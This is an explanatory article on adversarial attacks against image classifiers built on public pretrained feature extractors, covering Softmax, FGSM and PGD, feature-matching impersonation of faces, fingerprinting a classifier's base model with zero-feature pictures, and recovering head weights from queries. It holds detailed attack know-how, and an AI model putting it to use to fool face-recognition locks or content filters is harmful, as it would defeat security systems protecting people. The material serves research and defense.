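# Adversarial attacks on the feature extractors of transfer-learned image classifiers, and the weak points of the Softmax output layer

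## What are feature extractors, Softmax layers and adversarial perturbations?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as people's names or types of traffic sign. The classifiers discussed here are convolutional neural networks, which are chains of numerical operations (layers) whose weights are adjusted during training until the outputs match labelled examples. Training a large network from scratch takes many images and a lot of computing power. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Google's InceptionV3, a 48-layer network that needed about 1.28 million labelled images and two weeks on eight graphics processors. Most organisations lack the resources for this, so they download a network that somebody else has trained and published (a pretrained model), keep most of its layers,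 and train a small new part for their own task. Researchers call this transfer learning, and they call the resulting model a downstream classifier.

An attacker can download the same layers and study them to work out changes to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, that make the downstream classifier give a wrong answer. The attacks covered here change only the pictures, not the model's weights. In a backdoor attack, by contrast, someone plants a hidden trigger in the weights before publishing the model, as in the attack on image encoders in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026).

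### The extractor and the head

A convolutional network passes a picture through layers of small filters. The early layers respond to lines and edges, the later ones to larger patterns, and the second-to-last layer outputs a list of numbers called the feature vector. The network up to and including that layer is the feature extractor, written f, so a picture x has the feature vector f(x). Many papers call the extractor an encoder or a backbone. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) uses as its running example VGG-Face, a public face-recognition network whose feature vector has 4,096 entries.

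What follows the extractor is the head. It is usually a single layer that computes one weighted sum of the features for each class:

z = W f(x) + b

The matrix W holds a row of weights for each class, and b holds one constant for each class. The results, z, are the logits: raw scores that can take any value, positive or negative. The Softmax function then converts them into numbers between zero and one that add up to one. For class i,

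pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all classes. The classifier answers with the class that has the largest pᵢ, and that largest value is its confidence.

Training needs a measure of how wrong an output is, and the standard choice is the cross-entropy loss. If the correct class is k,

L = −ln pₖ = −zₖ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The loss is close to zero when the correct class gets nearly all the weight, and it grows without limit as pₖ approaches zero.

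For example, suppose an extractor outputs only two features and gives f(x) = (2, 1) for a picture of a cat. The head has three classes, cat, dog and bird, with weight rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and b is zero. The logits are then 2, 1 and −1. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 10.48, so Softmax gives 70.5% for cat, 25.9% for dog and 3.5% for bird. The loss is 0.35 with the label "cat" and would be 3.35 with the label "bird".

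Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling all three keeps their order but raises the confidence in "cat" from 70.5% to 88%, which is one reason why a high confidence is weak evidence that an answer is right.

The head's only input is the feature vector f(x), so two pictures with the same feature vector produce the same output, whatever the values of W and b. Wang and colleagues based their attack on this fact.

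### Three ways to reuse a pretrained model

Someone building a downstream classifier has to decide how much of the pretrained network to retrain. The option that requires the least computation is to freeze the whole extractor, keeping its published weights, and train only the head. Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, write this as minimising the cross-entropy loss over the head's weights alone. A second option is to freeze the early layers and retrain the later ones along with the head. The third, full fine-tuning, starts from the published weights and updates all of them.

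The gain over training from scratch can be large. Wang and colleagues took VGG-Face, a model trained on 2.6 million images of 2,622 people, and used it to build a classifier for 65 different people. With ten pictures per person, the classifier reached 93.47% accuracy. The same architecture, trained on the same pictures from random weights, did little better than guessing, which would give about 1.5% accuracy for 65 people.

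They then compared the three options on four tasks with fuller training sets (90 pictures per person for the faces). For the middle option, they tried every number of frozen layers and kept the best result.

| Task | Task of the pretrained model | Only the head trained | Some layers frozen | Everything fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | Other faces | 98.55% | 98.00% | 75.85% |
| 1,000 irises | Everyday objects | 88.27% | 88.22% | 81.72% |
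| 43 traffic signs | Everyday objects | 62.51% | 96.16% | 94.39% |
| 102 flowers | Everyday objects | 43.63% | 92.45% | 95.59% |

Freezing all the pretrained layers gives much higher accuracy than fine-tuning when the old and new tasks are alike, as with the faces, and much lower accuracy for signs and flowers, though the irises fit this pattern less neatly. The amount of data matters too. When Wang and colleagues cut the face data from 90 pictures per person to 50 and retrained two more layers, accuracy fell to 19.1%, while the classifier with only a new head kept 97.69%. A builder with a small dataset may therefore have to train only the head, which Wang and colleagues point out is the default in many software frameworks. The attacker also knows most about classifiers built this way, since their frozen layers are identical to the public ones.

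Many of the newer pretrained models have no classes of their own because they were trained by self-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled images. The training may, for instance, pull the feature vectors of similar images together and push those of dissimilar ones apart. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) names SimCLR from Google and MoCo from Meta among the published models. Such an encoder outputs only a feature vector. Its users have much the same choice of how to adapt it. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes the common methods as "linear evaluation", which adjusts only the last layer, and full fine-tuning.

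### Small changes that add up

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that an attacker adds to an image x so that the classifier mislabels x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the wrong class the attacker chose, such as a colleague whose face unlocks a door.

Without a limit the exercise would be trivial, because the attacker could simply paste in another picture. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, and most often they apply it to the largest change in any single pixel value:

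‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A common budget is ε = 8/255. A standard digital picture stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and software usually divides these by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each number by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Every pixel can change at once, each in its own direction. Some papers leave out the division and write the same budget as ε = 8.

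Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation for why such faint changes matter, starting from a single weighted sum over n pixel values. If the attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers each value that has a negative one by ε, the sum shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a fixed ε, the shift therefore grows in proportion to n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ε of 8/255 can move the sum by roughly 4,700 times m. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, and with weights of equal size it would typically move the sum by only about 12 times m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common deep networks, though not weighted sums themselves, behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to hold.

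Accuracy can fall steeply within this range of budgets. Abdelkader and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, then computed perturbations on one network and tested the perturbed pictures on another of the same design. The second network classified 85.75% of the pictures correctly at ε = 1/255, 67.41% at 2/255, 35.24% at 4/255, and 11.01% at 8/255, which is close to chance.

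Perturbation budgets set in different measures cannot be compared. The Euclidean norm, for example, adds up the squared changes over the whole picture, so it permits a large change in a few places. Wang and colleagues preferred DSSIM, a score from 0 to 1 that tracks how distorted a picture looks to people. Their DSSIM budget of 0.003 for faces is not equivalent to 0.003 on the pixel scale.

### The two standard gradient attacks

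Training computes how the loss changes with the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce it. To find a good δ, the attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. The gradient, ∇ₓL, is the list of these rates of change for all the pixels, and one backward pass through the network computes it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It ignores the size of each entry in the gradient and keeps only the sign, then moves every pixel by the full budget:

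x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the correct class. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong class and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that class. Either way, the attacker clips the result to the valid range of pixel values.

The toy head from above can illustrate FGSM if its two features are treated as pixels. The gradient of the loss for "cat" is about −0.33 for the first feature and +0.29 for the second, so FGSM lowers the first and raises the second. A step of 0.6 turns (2, 1) into (1.4, 1.6). The logits become 1.4, 1.6 and 0.2, and the prediction changes to "dog", with a confidence of 48%.

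The method is crude but effective on real data. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. That is far more than 8/255, but the digits stay legible because they are almost pure black and white. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

FGSM assumes that the gradient at the original picture still points the right way at the far end of the step. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that its designers meant it to be fast, not optimal. Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects course along the way. It takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

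xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection. If a step moves a pixel beyond the budget, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest permitted value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start the procedure from a random point within the budget because the original image can be a poor starting point.

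They trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked pictures to make it more resistant, then tested it with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% after twenty steps. Testing only with FGSM would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

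Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out rare, isolated perturbations that do far more damage.

Both formulas require the gradient of the whole classifier, including the head. An attacker who has only the extractor must replace the loss with one that can be computed from feature vectors. For example, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) uses PGD to push the altered picture's feature vector away from the original's.

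### What the attacker knows

For transfer-learned classifiers three levels of knowledge matter most.

| | White-box attacker | Grey-box attacker | Black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the published pretrained model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changes that fine-tuning made to those weights | Yes | No | No |
| Weights of the head | Yes | No | No |
| Classes and training pictures | Yes | Usually not | No |
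| Answers of the finished classifier | Yes | None, or a few | Yes, often very many |

White-box access is rare in practice because few companies publish the weights of their deployed systems. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case. Black-box attackers have to learn about the model by querying it. NIST says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries per attack, while Arakelyan and colleagues cite budgets from 1,000 to 100,000. A service that limits or monitors queries can make either number hard to reach. A grey-box attacker can work offline with public files and may need to send the classifier only the finished image.

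Papers use these names inconsistently. NIST applies "gray-box" to everything between white-box and black-box, including an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its weights. Arakelyan and colleagues use it only when the attacker has at least the pretrained weights, and *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) reserves it for an attacker who has the public model but no details of the downstream task. Wang and colleagues describe nearly the same attacker as having white-box access to the teacher (the pretrained model) and black-box access to the student (the downstream classifier). Abdelkader and colleagues call the attack "headless", *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) calls it black-box, *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) calls it "quasi-black-box", and Lei, Yang and Zhang call it "semi-black-box".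 The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) uses "grey-box" for any attack crafted on one model and used against another, even when their architectures differ widely. A success rate for a "black-box" attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the attacker had the extractor's weights.

### Measures of success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right after an attack, and it is always measured against a particular attack and budget, as the gap between FGSM and PGD shows. Zhou and colleagues call robust accuracy "malicious accuracy".

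Papers compute attack success rate in at least two ways. Arakelyan and colleagues count every test picture whose altered version gets a wrong label, so the rate equals one minus the robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues count only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. If a classifier labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly before an attack and only 20 of those 80 afterwards, and the other 20 pictures stay wrong, the success rate is 80% by the first method and 75% by the second. An attack that had no effect on this classifier would score 20% by the first method and zero by the second. The difference is largest for classifiers with poor clean accuracy, which are common when a frozen extractor is applied to an unfamiliar task.

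A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier assigns the altered picture to the intended class. Wang and colleagues draw 1,000 random pairs of a source and a target picture and count how often the altered source receives the target's label. The accuracy that remains after a targeted attack can be misleading. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) steered all the altered CIFAR-10 pictures into the chosen class for most of the encoders they tested, yet the classifiers still scored 10.21% accuracy. When every picture is assigned to the same class, the pictures that truly belong to it count as correct. With ten equally common classes, a robust accuracy of 10% can therefore mean that the attack succeeded on every picture.

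## How can an attacker fool a classifier by studying only the part it borrowed?

Suppose a company builds a face-recognition door lock by adding a new head to VGG-Face, and an intruder wants to pass for an employee. The intruder has a photograph of the employee, xₜ, and alters a photograph of their own face slightly into a picture x′. If the frozen extractor outputs exactly the same feature vector for both, then

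W f(x′) + b = W f(xₜ) + b

and the lock treats both pictures alike. The intruder needs only the public copy of VGG-Face for this, and not the head's weights, the number of people the lock recognises or the company's training pictures.

The argument holds whether the head has one layer or several, since all of them work from f(x). Wang and colleagues state it for any layer K, if the builder froze the network up to K. If two pictures produce the same numbers at layer K, every later layer receives the same input for both, whether or not the builder retrained those layers. Some networks, such as ResNet50, have shortcuts that carry numbers past several layers. The argument covers these networks too if K is the end of a block, because each block takes its input only from the block before it.

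The attack also works only if the lock correctly identifies the employee's photograph. If it identifies that photograph as a colleague, it will identify the altered picture as the same colleague.

### When the match is only approximate

An attacker limited to faint changes to a picture can rarely match thousands of features exactly. For a single-layer head, a short calculation shows how much the remaining mismatch matters.

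Take two classes, A and B, with weight rows w_A and w_B. The logit margin between them is

m = z_A − z_B = (w_A − w_B) · f(x) + (b_A − b_B)

and the classifier prefers A to B as long as m is positive. If the attacker's alteration shifts the feature vector by Δf, the constants cancel out and the margin changes by

Δm = (w_A − w_B) · Δf

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths. Therefore

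|Δm| ≤ ‖w_A − w_B‖ · ‖Δf‖

and a shift that overturns A in favour of B must be longer than m / ‖w_A − w_B‖.

For example, let the features be (3, 1) and the weight rows be (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, with no constants. The logits are 3 and 1, so the margin is 2. The difference between the weight rows is (1, −1), which has length √2, so the shortest shift that can reach a tie has length 2/√2 = √2, or about 1.41. The shift (−1, 1) has that length and moves the features to (2, 2), where the two classes tie. Any larger shift in the same direction changes the answer to B.

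The direction of the shift matters as much as its length. A shift of (1, 1) is just as long, but it leads to (4, 2), where the margin is still 2. With 4,096 features, a random direction is almost at right angles to w_A − w_B, so typically only about 1/64 of the shift's length changes the margin. An attacker who shifted the features in a random direction would have to shift them about 64 times as far as one who knew the best direction.

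An attacker who knows nothing about the head can still choose a direction by moving the original picture's features toward those of a target picture. Suppose the target has the features (1, 3), so that B wins by 2. By the same inequality, every picture whose features lie less than √2 from (1, 3) also gets the answer B. The original picture at (3, 1) is 2√2 away, so the attacker has to cover only a little more than half the distance. With more than two classes, there is one such limit for each of B's rivals, and the attacker has to get within the smallest.

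High confidence does not make the classifier harder to fool here. Doubling all the weights in the example doubles the margin to 4, which raises the confidence in A from 88% to 98%. But it also doubles ‖w_A − w_B‖, so the distance to the tie remains √2.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove the bound for any number of classes and test how tight it is. They trained single-layer heads on extractors that other researchers had already hardened against attacks. One head classified CIFAR-10 pictures using an extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Under attack, it classified 42.2% of the pictures correctly, although the bound guaranteed a stable answer for only 13.4%. Every picture with a guarantee kept its label. The figures differ because the bound assumes the features shift in the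 worst possible direction, so an attacker who shifts them beyond the limit may still fail.

They also measured how far an attack could shift the features. For an extractor pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average shift was 1.27 on ImageNet pictures, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Under attack, the clothes classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to zero. An extractor hardened against attacks on one kind of picture can evidently be vulnerable on another, which is a problem for builders whose task differs from the original one.

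### Copying the features of another picture

The technique of imitating another picture's features is older than its use against transfer learning. Earlier attacks had worked on the Softmax outputs or the logits, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, worked on an inner layer instead. They took a source picture x and a "guide" picture x_g of something else, and searched for the altered picture that solves

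minimise ‖f_K(x′) − f_K(x_g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε

where f_K(x) stands for the numbers that layer K outputs. Their usual budget was 10 steps on the 0–255 scale, slightly more than the common 8.

They tried this on 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures with Caffenet, an image classifier whose second-to-last layer has 4,096 features. None of the altered pictures kept its source's label, and 95% took the guide's label, although the search did not use labels. On average, the search reduced the distance between the picture's features and the guide's to 12% of the original. In the two-feature example above, anything under 50% would have been enough.

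The result does not fit well with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial perturbations, in which many tiny changes add up because networks are nearly linear. Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source picture and repeated the search. The perturbations found this way never reduced the distance between the features below about 80% of its original value. They could also imitate features in networks with random weights, and when those weights were orthonormal (of unit length and at right angles to one another), the remaining distance was again 12%. They take this as a sign that the architecture itself may be partly responsible, whatever the network has learned.

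The method often failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures unless the researchers allowed visible changes. Pictures made for one network fooled another only 54% of the time on average, and usually without producing the guide's label. To control which wrong label the classifier gives, an attacker needs the extractor's actual weights, which a public pretrained model provides.

### The attack on transfer-learned classifiers

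Sabour and colleagues tested the networks with their original heads. Wang and colleagues later applied a method they acknowledge is similar to classifiers with new heads that the attacker has never seen.

The attacker begins with a source picture xₛ, a target picture xₜ of the person to impersonate, and a layer K. For a classifier with a fully frozen extractor, the best choice of K is the last layer before the head, which is layer 15 of 16 in VGG-Face. The attacker runs xₜ through the pretrained model and records the output of that layer, T_K(xₜ). The task is then to

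minimise ‖T_K(x′) − T_K(xₜ)‖ subject to d(x′, xₛ) < P

where d measures the visible change and P is the budget.

For d, Wang and colleagues use DSSIM, which is (1 − SSIM)/2. SSIM is a similarity score that multiplies three comparisons between pictures x and y:

SSIM = (2μₓμ_y + C₁)/(μₓ² + μ_y² + C₁) · (2σₓσ_y + C₂)/(σₓ² + σ_y² + C₂) · (σₓ_y + C₃)/(σₓσ_y + C₃)

The first factor compares average brightness (μ), the second compares contrast (the standard deviation σ), and the third uses the covariance σ_xy to measure how closely the light and dark areas match in position. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by values near zero. For identical pictures, all three factors are 1, so DSSIM is zero. Wang and colleagues used a version that repeats the comparison at several resolutions.

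They chose P = 0.003 for faces after looking at altered pictures themselves and finding the changes undetectable. They also ran the attack with a Euclidean budget that gave a similar success rate, and it often left marks on the faces that they compare to tattoos. They judged the DSSIM version invisible from their own inspection and did not test it on outside viewers.

A strict limit is awkward for a gradient method, so they turn it into a penalty and minimise

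‖T_K(x′) − T_K(xₜ)‖ + λ · (max(d(x′, xₛ) − P, 0))²

As long as the picture is within budget, the second term is zero and the search only improves the match. Once the picture exceeds the budget, the penalty pushes it back. The coefficient λ must be very large because the overshoots are tiny. With P = 0.003, for example, a picture at 0.005 incurs a penalty of only 0.000004λ. To keep pixel values between 0 and 255, the attacker expresses each one through the tanh function, whose output stays within a fixed range.

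Wang and colleagues ran 2,000 steps of this search for each pair of pictures, which took about two minutes on one graphics processor. The attacker sends the classifier no queries before submitting the finished picture.

In an untargeted attack, an attacker with access to the head could follow the gradient to the nearest class boundary, but the extractor alone doesn't show where the boundaries are. Wang and colleagues therefore take five target pictures from five different classes, run the search towards each one, and keep the result that matches its target most closely. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, including one outside the five classes.

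### Faces, irises and the choice of layer

Wang and colleagues attacked the 65-person face classifier with randomly paired pictures and the budget of 0.003. The altered picture received the target's label in 92.6% of cases, and the untargeted attack succeeded every time. Random pairing made the targeted attack harder, since the two faces often differed in gender, lighting, skin tone or expression. A real attacker could pick a similar-looking source. In *Risks of Transferring Knowledge from Deep Models*, a short early account of the attack, Wang, Yao and colleagues observe that the changes are mostly in the hair and along the edges of the face, where they are hard to notice.

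The iris classifier, which distinguishes 1,000 people, resisted the attack no better. With a larger budget of 0.005, the attack succeeded in 95.9% of targeted and 100% of untargeted attempts. Both classifiers had fully frozen extractors. Targeted success was much lower against the traffic-sign and flower classifiers, whose builders had retrained some or all of the borrowed layers.

These figures assume that the attacker imitates the best layer. When Wang and colleagues imitated shallower layers of the same network, the success rate of targeted attacks stayed above 88.4% for faces down to layer 13. At layer 10 and below, it dropped to 1.2% for faces and to less than 40% for irises.

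An exact match at layer 5 would work as well as one at layer 15, because all the later layers would then match too, but the attacker cannot get as close at layer 5. It is hard to give one face the lines and edges of another without visibly changing it, but many different arrangements of pixels can produce the larger patterns that deeper layers detect.

Sabour and colleagues' measurements on Caffenet support this. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 10 steps, 66% of the distance to the guide remained at the second convolutional layer, compared with 12% at the second-to-last layer. Raising the limit to 25 steps still left 45% at the shallow layer. The shallow layer also outputs far more numbers (186,624 against 4,096), but the count alone does not determine how close the attack can get. The attack got closer to the guide at a layer with 64,896 numbers than at a shallower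 one with 43,264.

This difficulty alone does not help the builder, because the attacker can choose which layer to imitate. When the whole extractor is frozen, the easiest layer to imitate is also the one that feeds directly into the head.

### Why the iris results overstate the attack

The untargeted attack on the iris classifier succeeded in nearly 100% of cases whichever layer Wang and colleagues chose, even shallow layers where the match must have been poor. They concluded that the classifier is so sensitive to noise that almost any disturbance changes its output.

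In a separate test, deleting a random 2% of the pixels from ordinary iris pictures cut accuracy from 88.27% to 51.93%, even with a majority vote over three random deletions. The attack's 100% untargeted success rate on irises is therefore poor evidence for feature matching, because much cruder changes might have done nearly as well. This objection does not apply to faces, since the face classifier still had 91.4% accuracy with about 40% of the pixels deleted.

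The classifier's fragility also doesn't explain the targeted result for irises. If noise simply gave each picture a random wrong label, that label would match the intended person about once in 999 attempts, but the attack succeeded 95.9% of the time. Targeted success fell at shallow layers, as expected if it depended on a close match. Fragility may still have helped the attacker, and the experiment cannot isolate its effect. An iris scanner that loses about two-fifths of its accuracy when 2% of pixels are missing would be of doubtful practical use even without attackers.

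### Shifting the features in a useful direction

A simpler attack, which is to fool the pretrained model on its own classes and hope that the new classifier fails too, rarely worked when Wang and colleagues tested it. They used Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Fewer than 0.3% of the altered pictures fooled any of the four downstream classifiers.

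They attribute the failure to the new head, which draws its boundaries between classes in different places. The margin formula supports this explanation, because the attack shifts the features along a direction that matters for the old weight rows, and the new rows may be nearly at right angles to it. The size of the perturbations probably matters too. They must have been very small, because even the iris classifier, which fails under slight noise, withstood them. The test doesn't show whether a stronger attack on the old classes would carry over better.

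An attacker can also push the image's features away from their original position, which requires no target picture. Arakelyan and colleagues do this by maximising 1 − cos(f(x), f(x′)), where the cosine measures how closely the two feature vectors point the same way. The search has to start from a slightly randomised copy of the image, because at the original the cosine is at its maximum and the gradient is zero.

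Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, compared this undirected push with a directed one. They attacked detectors that distinguish photographs from AI-generated pictures. Each detector combined a small head with a frozen vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a grid of patches. For the directed attack, they trained a substitute head on real and generated pictures, then used PGD to move each picture's features away from its true class and towards the other. They also tried an undirected push on the output of a single trained layer placed on top of the extractor. All the attacks had a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the table shows the percentage of correctly classified pictures that each attack made the detector misclassify.

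| Extractor | Undirected push on the features | Undirected push after one trained layer | Directed push with a substitute head | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Swin | 51% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| DINOv2 | 28% | 49% | 56% | 62% |

For CLIP and Swin, most of the improvement came from the trained layer, before the attack had any target. This layer picks out the features that separate real pictures from generated ones, so the attacker wastes less of the budget on features that the detector ignores. To train it, the attacker must know the task and collect labelled examples. In the tests in the table, Musso and colleagues trained the attack on the same dataset as the detectors, which most grey-box attackers would not have. The detectors also had only two classes, and their heads had two layers, so the single-layer margin bound does not directly apply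 to them.

DINOv2 resisted the attack better than the others, but it also resisted the white-box attack better. Keeping the head secret gave it little extra protection, because knowing the detector's weights raised the attacker's success rate only from 56% to 62%.

### Training a network to produce the perturbations

The search of Wang and colleagues starts afresh for each picture. Lei and colleagues use almost the same objective to train a second network, a generator, which then produces a perturbation for any new picture in a single pass. They pick one target picture xₜ, which they call the "threat image", and train the generator to minimise

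2 · ‖f(x′) − f(xₜ)‖ + ‖x′ − x‖

The second term keeps the change small, and after each training step they also clip the perturbation to a fixed budget.

The tests covered ten extractors, most of them self-supervised and all ResNet-18 models pretrained on CIFAR-10. In most combinations of extractor and dataset, the classifier gave more than 95% of the altered pictures the label of the threat image. The lowest rate was 21.2%, for an extractor called MoCo v3, when the generator had trained on CIFAR-10 pictures and the downstream classifier sorted photographs of animals. When the generator trained on the animal photographs instead, the rate for the same extractor rose to 91.2%, so the weak point seems to have been the generator rather than the extractor. An attacker who uses a generator saves two minutes per picture but has to guess what kind of pictures the classifier will receive.

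Lei and colleagues present this as the first targeted attack on pretrained encoders. It may be the first on self-supervised encoders, but Wang and colleagues had used the same kind of feature matching eight years earlier for targeted attacks on extractors trained with labels.

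## How does an attacker find out which pretrained model a classifier was built on?

Feature matching works only if the attacker uses the same feature extractor as the classifier. An intruder who imitates an employee's features in VGG-Face will probably fail if the company built its face-recognition lock on another network. But most builders choose from a short list of public models, so an attacker can test each one, and can sometimes look up which one the builder used.

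### A short list of candidates

In 2018, Wang and colleagues found that the large machine-learning platforms offered few pretrained models. Google Cloud ML, a service for training models on Google's computers, offered InceptionV3 and several versions of a smaller network, MobileNet, for image classification. PyTorch, a software library, came with six image classifiers. The platforms' tutorials, which attackers can also read, told users which model to start from and which layers to freeze.

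Shared extractors also let one altered picture fool many classifiers. A stop sign altered to match the features of a speed-limit sign can fool any traffic-sign classifier that uses a frozen copy of the same extractor, no matter who trained the head. Wang and colleagues compare this to a flaw in a popular software library, which exposes every program that relies on it.

Recent download figures suggest that a small number of models still dominates. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (Bourdois, 2025) reports that the main public library of models then held about 2.1 million, and that the 1,000 most downloaded accounted for 77.89% of all downloads. Among the 50 most popular publishers, vision models made up 21.2% of downloads, including 11.1% for image classifiers. In a 2026 Hugging Face listing of vision transformers, a filter for sexual images had 45.7 million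 downloads and a general-purpose Google model had 3.9 million, while the models listed around them had at most about 52,000. The filter's builder fine-tuned it from another Google model and published the result, so attackers have white-box access to the classifier of any website that uses the filter unchanged.

Download counts are only a rough guide to use. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, note that automated software keeps downloading old models without using them. They counted at most one download per user per day and found that 2,875 models, about 0.15% of those on Hugging Face, received 49.6% of downloads. Hugging Face (2026) attributes the same 49.6% to 200 models, but 200 is the number of models that Longpre and colleagues drew from each week of their five-year record.

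They also found that Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads before late 2022 and have since lost much of that share to smaller developers. These totals include language models, and a download does not show that anyone built a classifier. Still, the totals support the idea that an attacker can cover many likely choices with a fairly short list of models.

### Looking up the answer

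If a builder publishes the finished classifier, its page may name the pretrained model it was built on. The data for *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) include a field for each entry's base model, though Bourdois found that such information is often incomplete, especially for older models.

Researchers can also infer a model's parent by examining the model itself. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) describes MoTHer, which relies on simple features of the weights, and Neural Lineage, which compares how models behave on data. According to *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026), Neural Lineage requires the fine-tuning data, which a builder who wants to hide the model's parent is unlikely to release.

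Phone apps often contain the whole classifier, and attackers can extract it with standard reverse-engineering tools. In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) successfully attacked all ten Android apps they tried by finding similar pretrained models on TensorFlow Hub, a public model library. In the follow-up *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) also identified how the builder had adapted the pretrained model, and used this to build a similar classifier on which to prepare the attack.

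### A picture with no features

A classifier on a company's server offers no weights to inspect, but it answers queries. Wang and colleagues identify its extractor with a "fingerprint" picture whose feature vector is all zeros. For a single-layer head, the logits of such a picture are

z = W · 0 + b = b

so only the constants in b affect the answer. To craft the picture, the attacker uses the same search as for feature matching, but with zeros as the target. If the classifier has a frozen copy of the candidate's extractor, its outputs will depend on b alone. If it has a different extractor, the picture will almost certainly produce some features, and the logits will vary as usual.

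The attacker does not know b, but Wang and colleagues expected its entries to be nearly equal, in which case Softmax spreads its weight almost evenly over the classes. They measured the spread with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth. For Softmax outputs over C classes, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / (2C)

G is zero when all classes get the same probability and reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/C, when one class gets all the probability. In the earlier example with cat, dog and bird, b was zero, so a picture with the features (0, 0) would get one third for each class and a G of zero. The cat picture, with 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%, has a G of 0.45.

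Wang and colleagues tested the idea on seven classifiers, each with a frozen extractor from a different pretrained model. When they set the features to zero directly, G was below 0.011 for all seven. On ordinary test pictures, G ranged from 0.648 to 0.999, with a median of 0.941. Five of the classifiers had 17 classes, which makes their maximum G 16/17, or 0.941, so they typically gave nearly all the weight to one class.

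They then crafted ten fingerprint pictures for each candidate and averaged the results. G was at most 0.058 for the right pretrained model and at least 0.443 for the wrong ones, so they suggest a cut-off of 0.1. The method could also distinguish two versions of InceptionV3 that Google released in 2015 and 2016. Testing seven candidates takes 70 queries.

However, b may be uneven. The face classifier was trained on the same number of pictures of each person, so its head was unlikely to learn a strong bias towards any of them. A head trained mostly on one class might have a strong bias towards that class, which could cause the cut-off to reject the right model.

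The fingerprint also leaks part of the head. Since the logits equal b, the Softmax outputs satisfy

ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ = bᵢ − bⱼ

and the attacker learns b up to a constant that makes no difference to the answer. The same algebra extends to W. Once the attacker knows the extractor, each further picture with known features gives one linear equation for the difference between any two weight rows. With 4,096 features, 4,097 suitable pictures would in principle determine everything about a single-layer head that affects its answers, if the service returns its probabilities without much rounding. At that point the grey-box attacker has become a white-box one.

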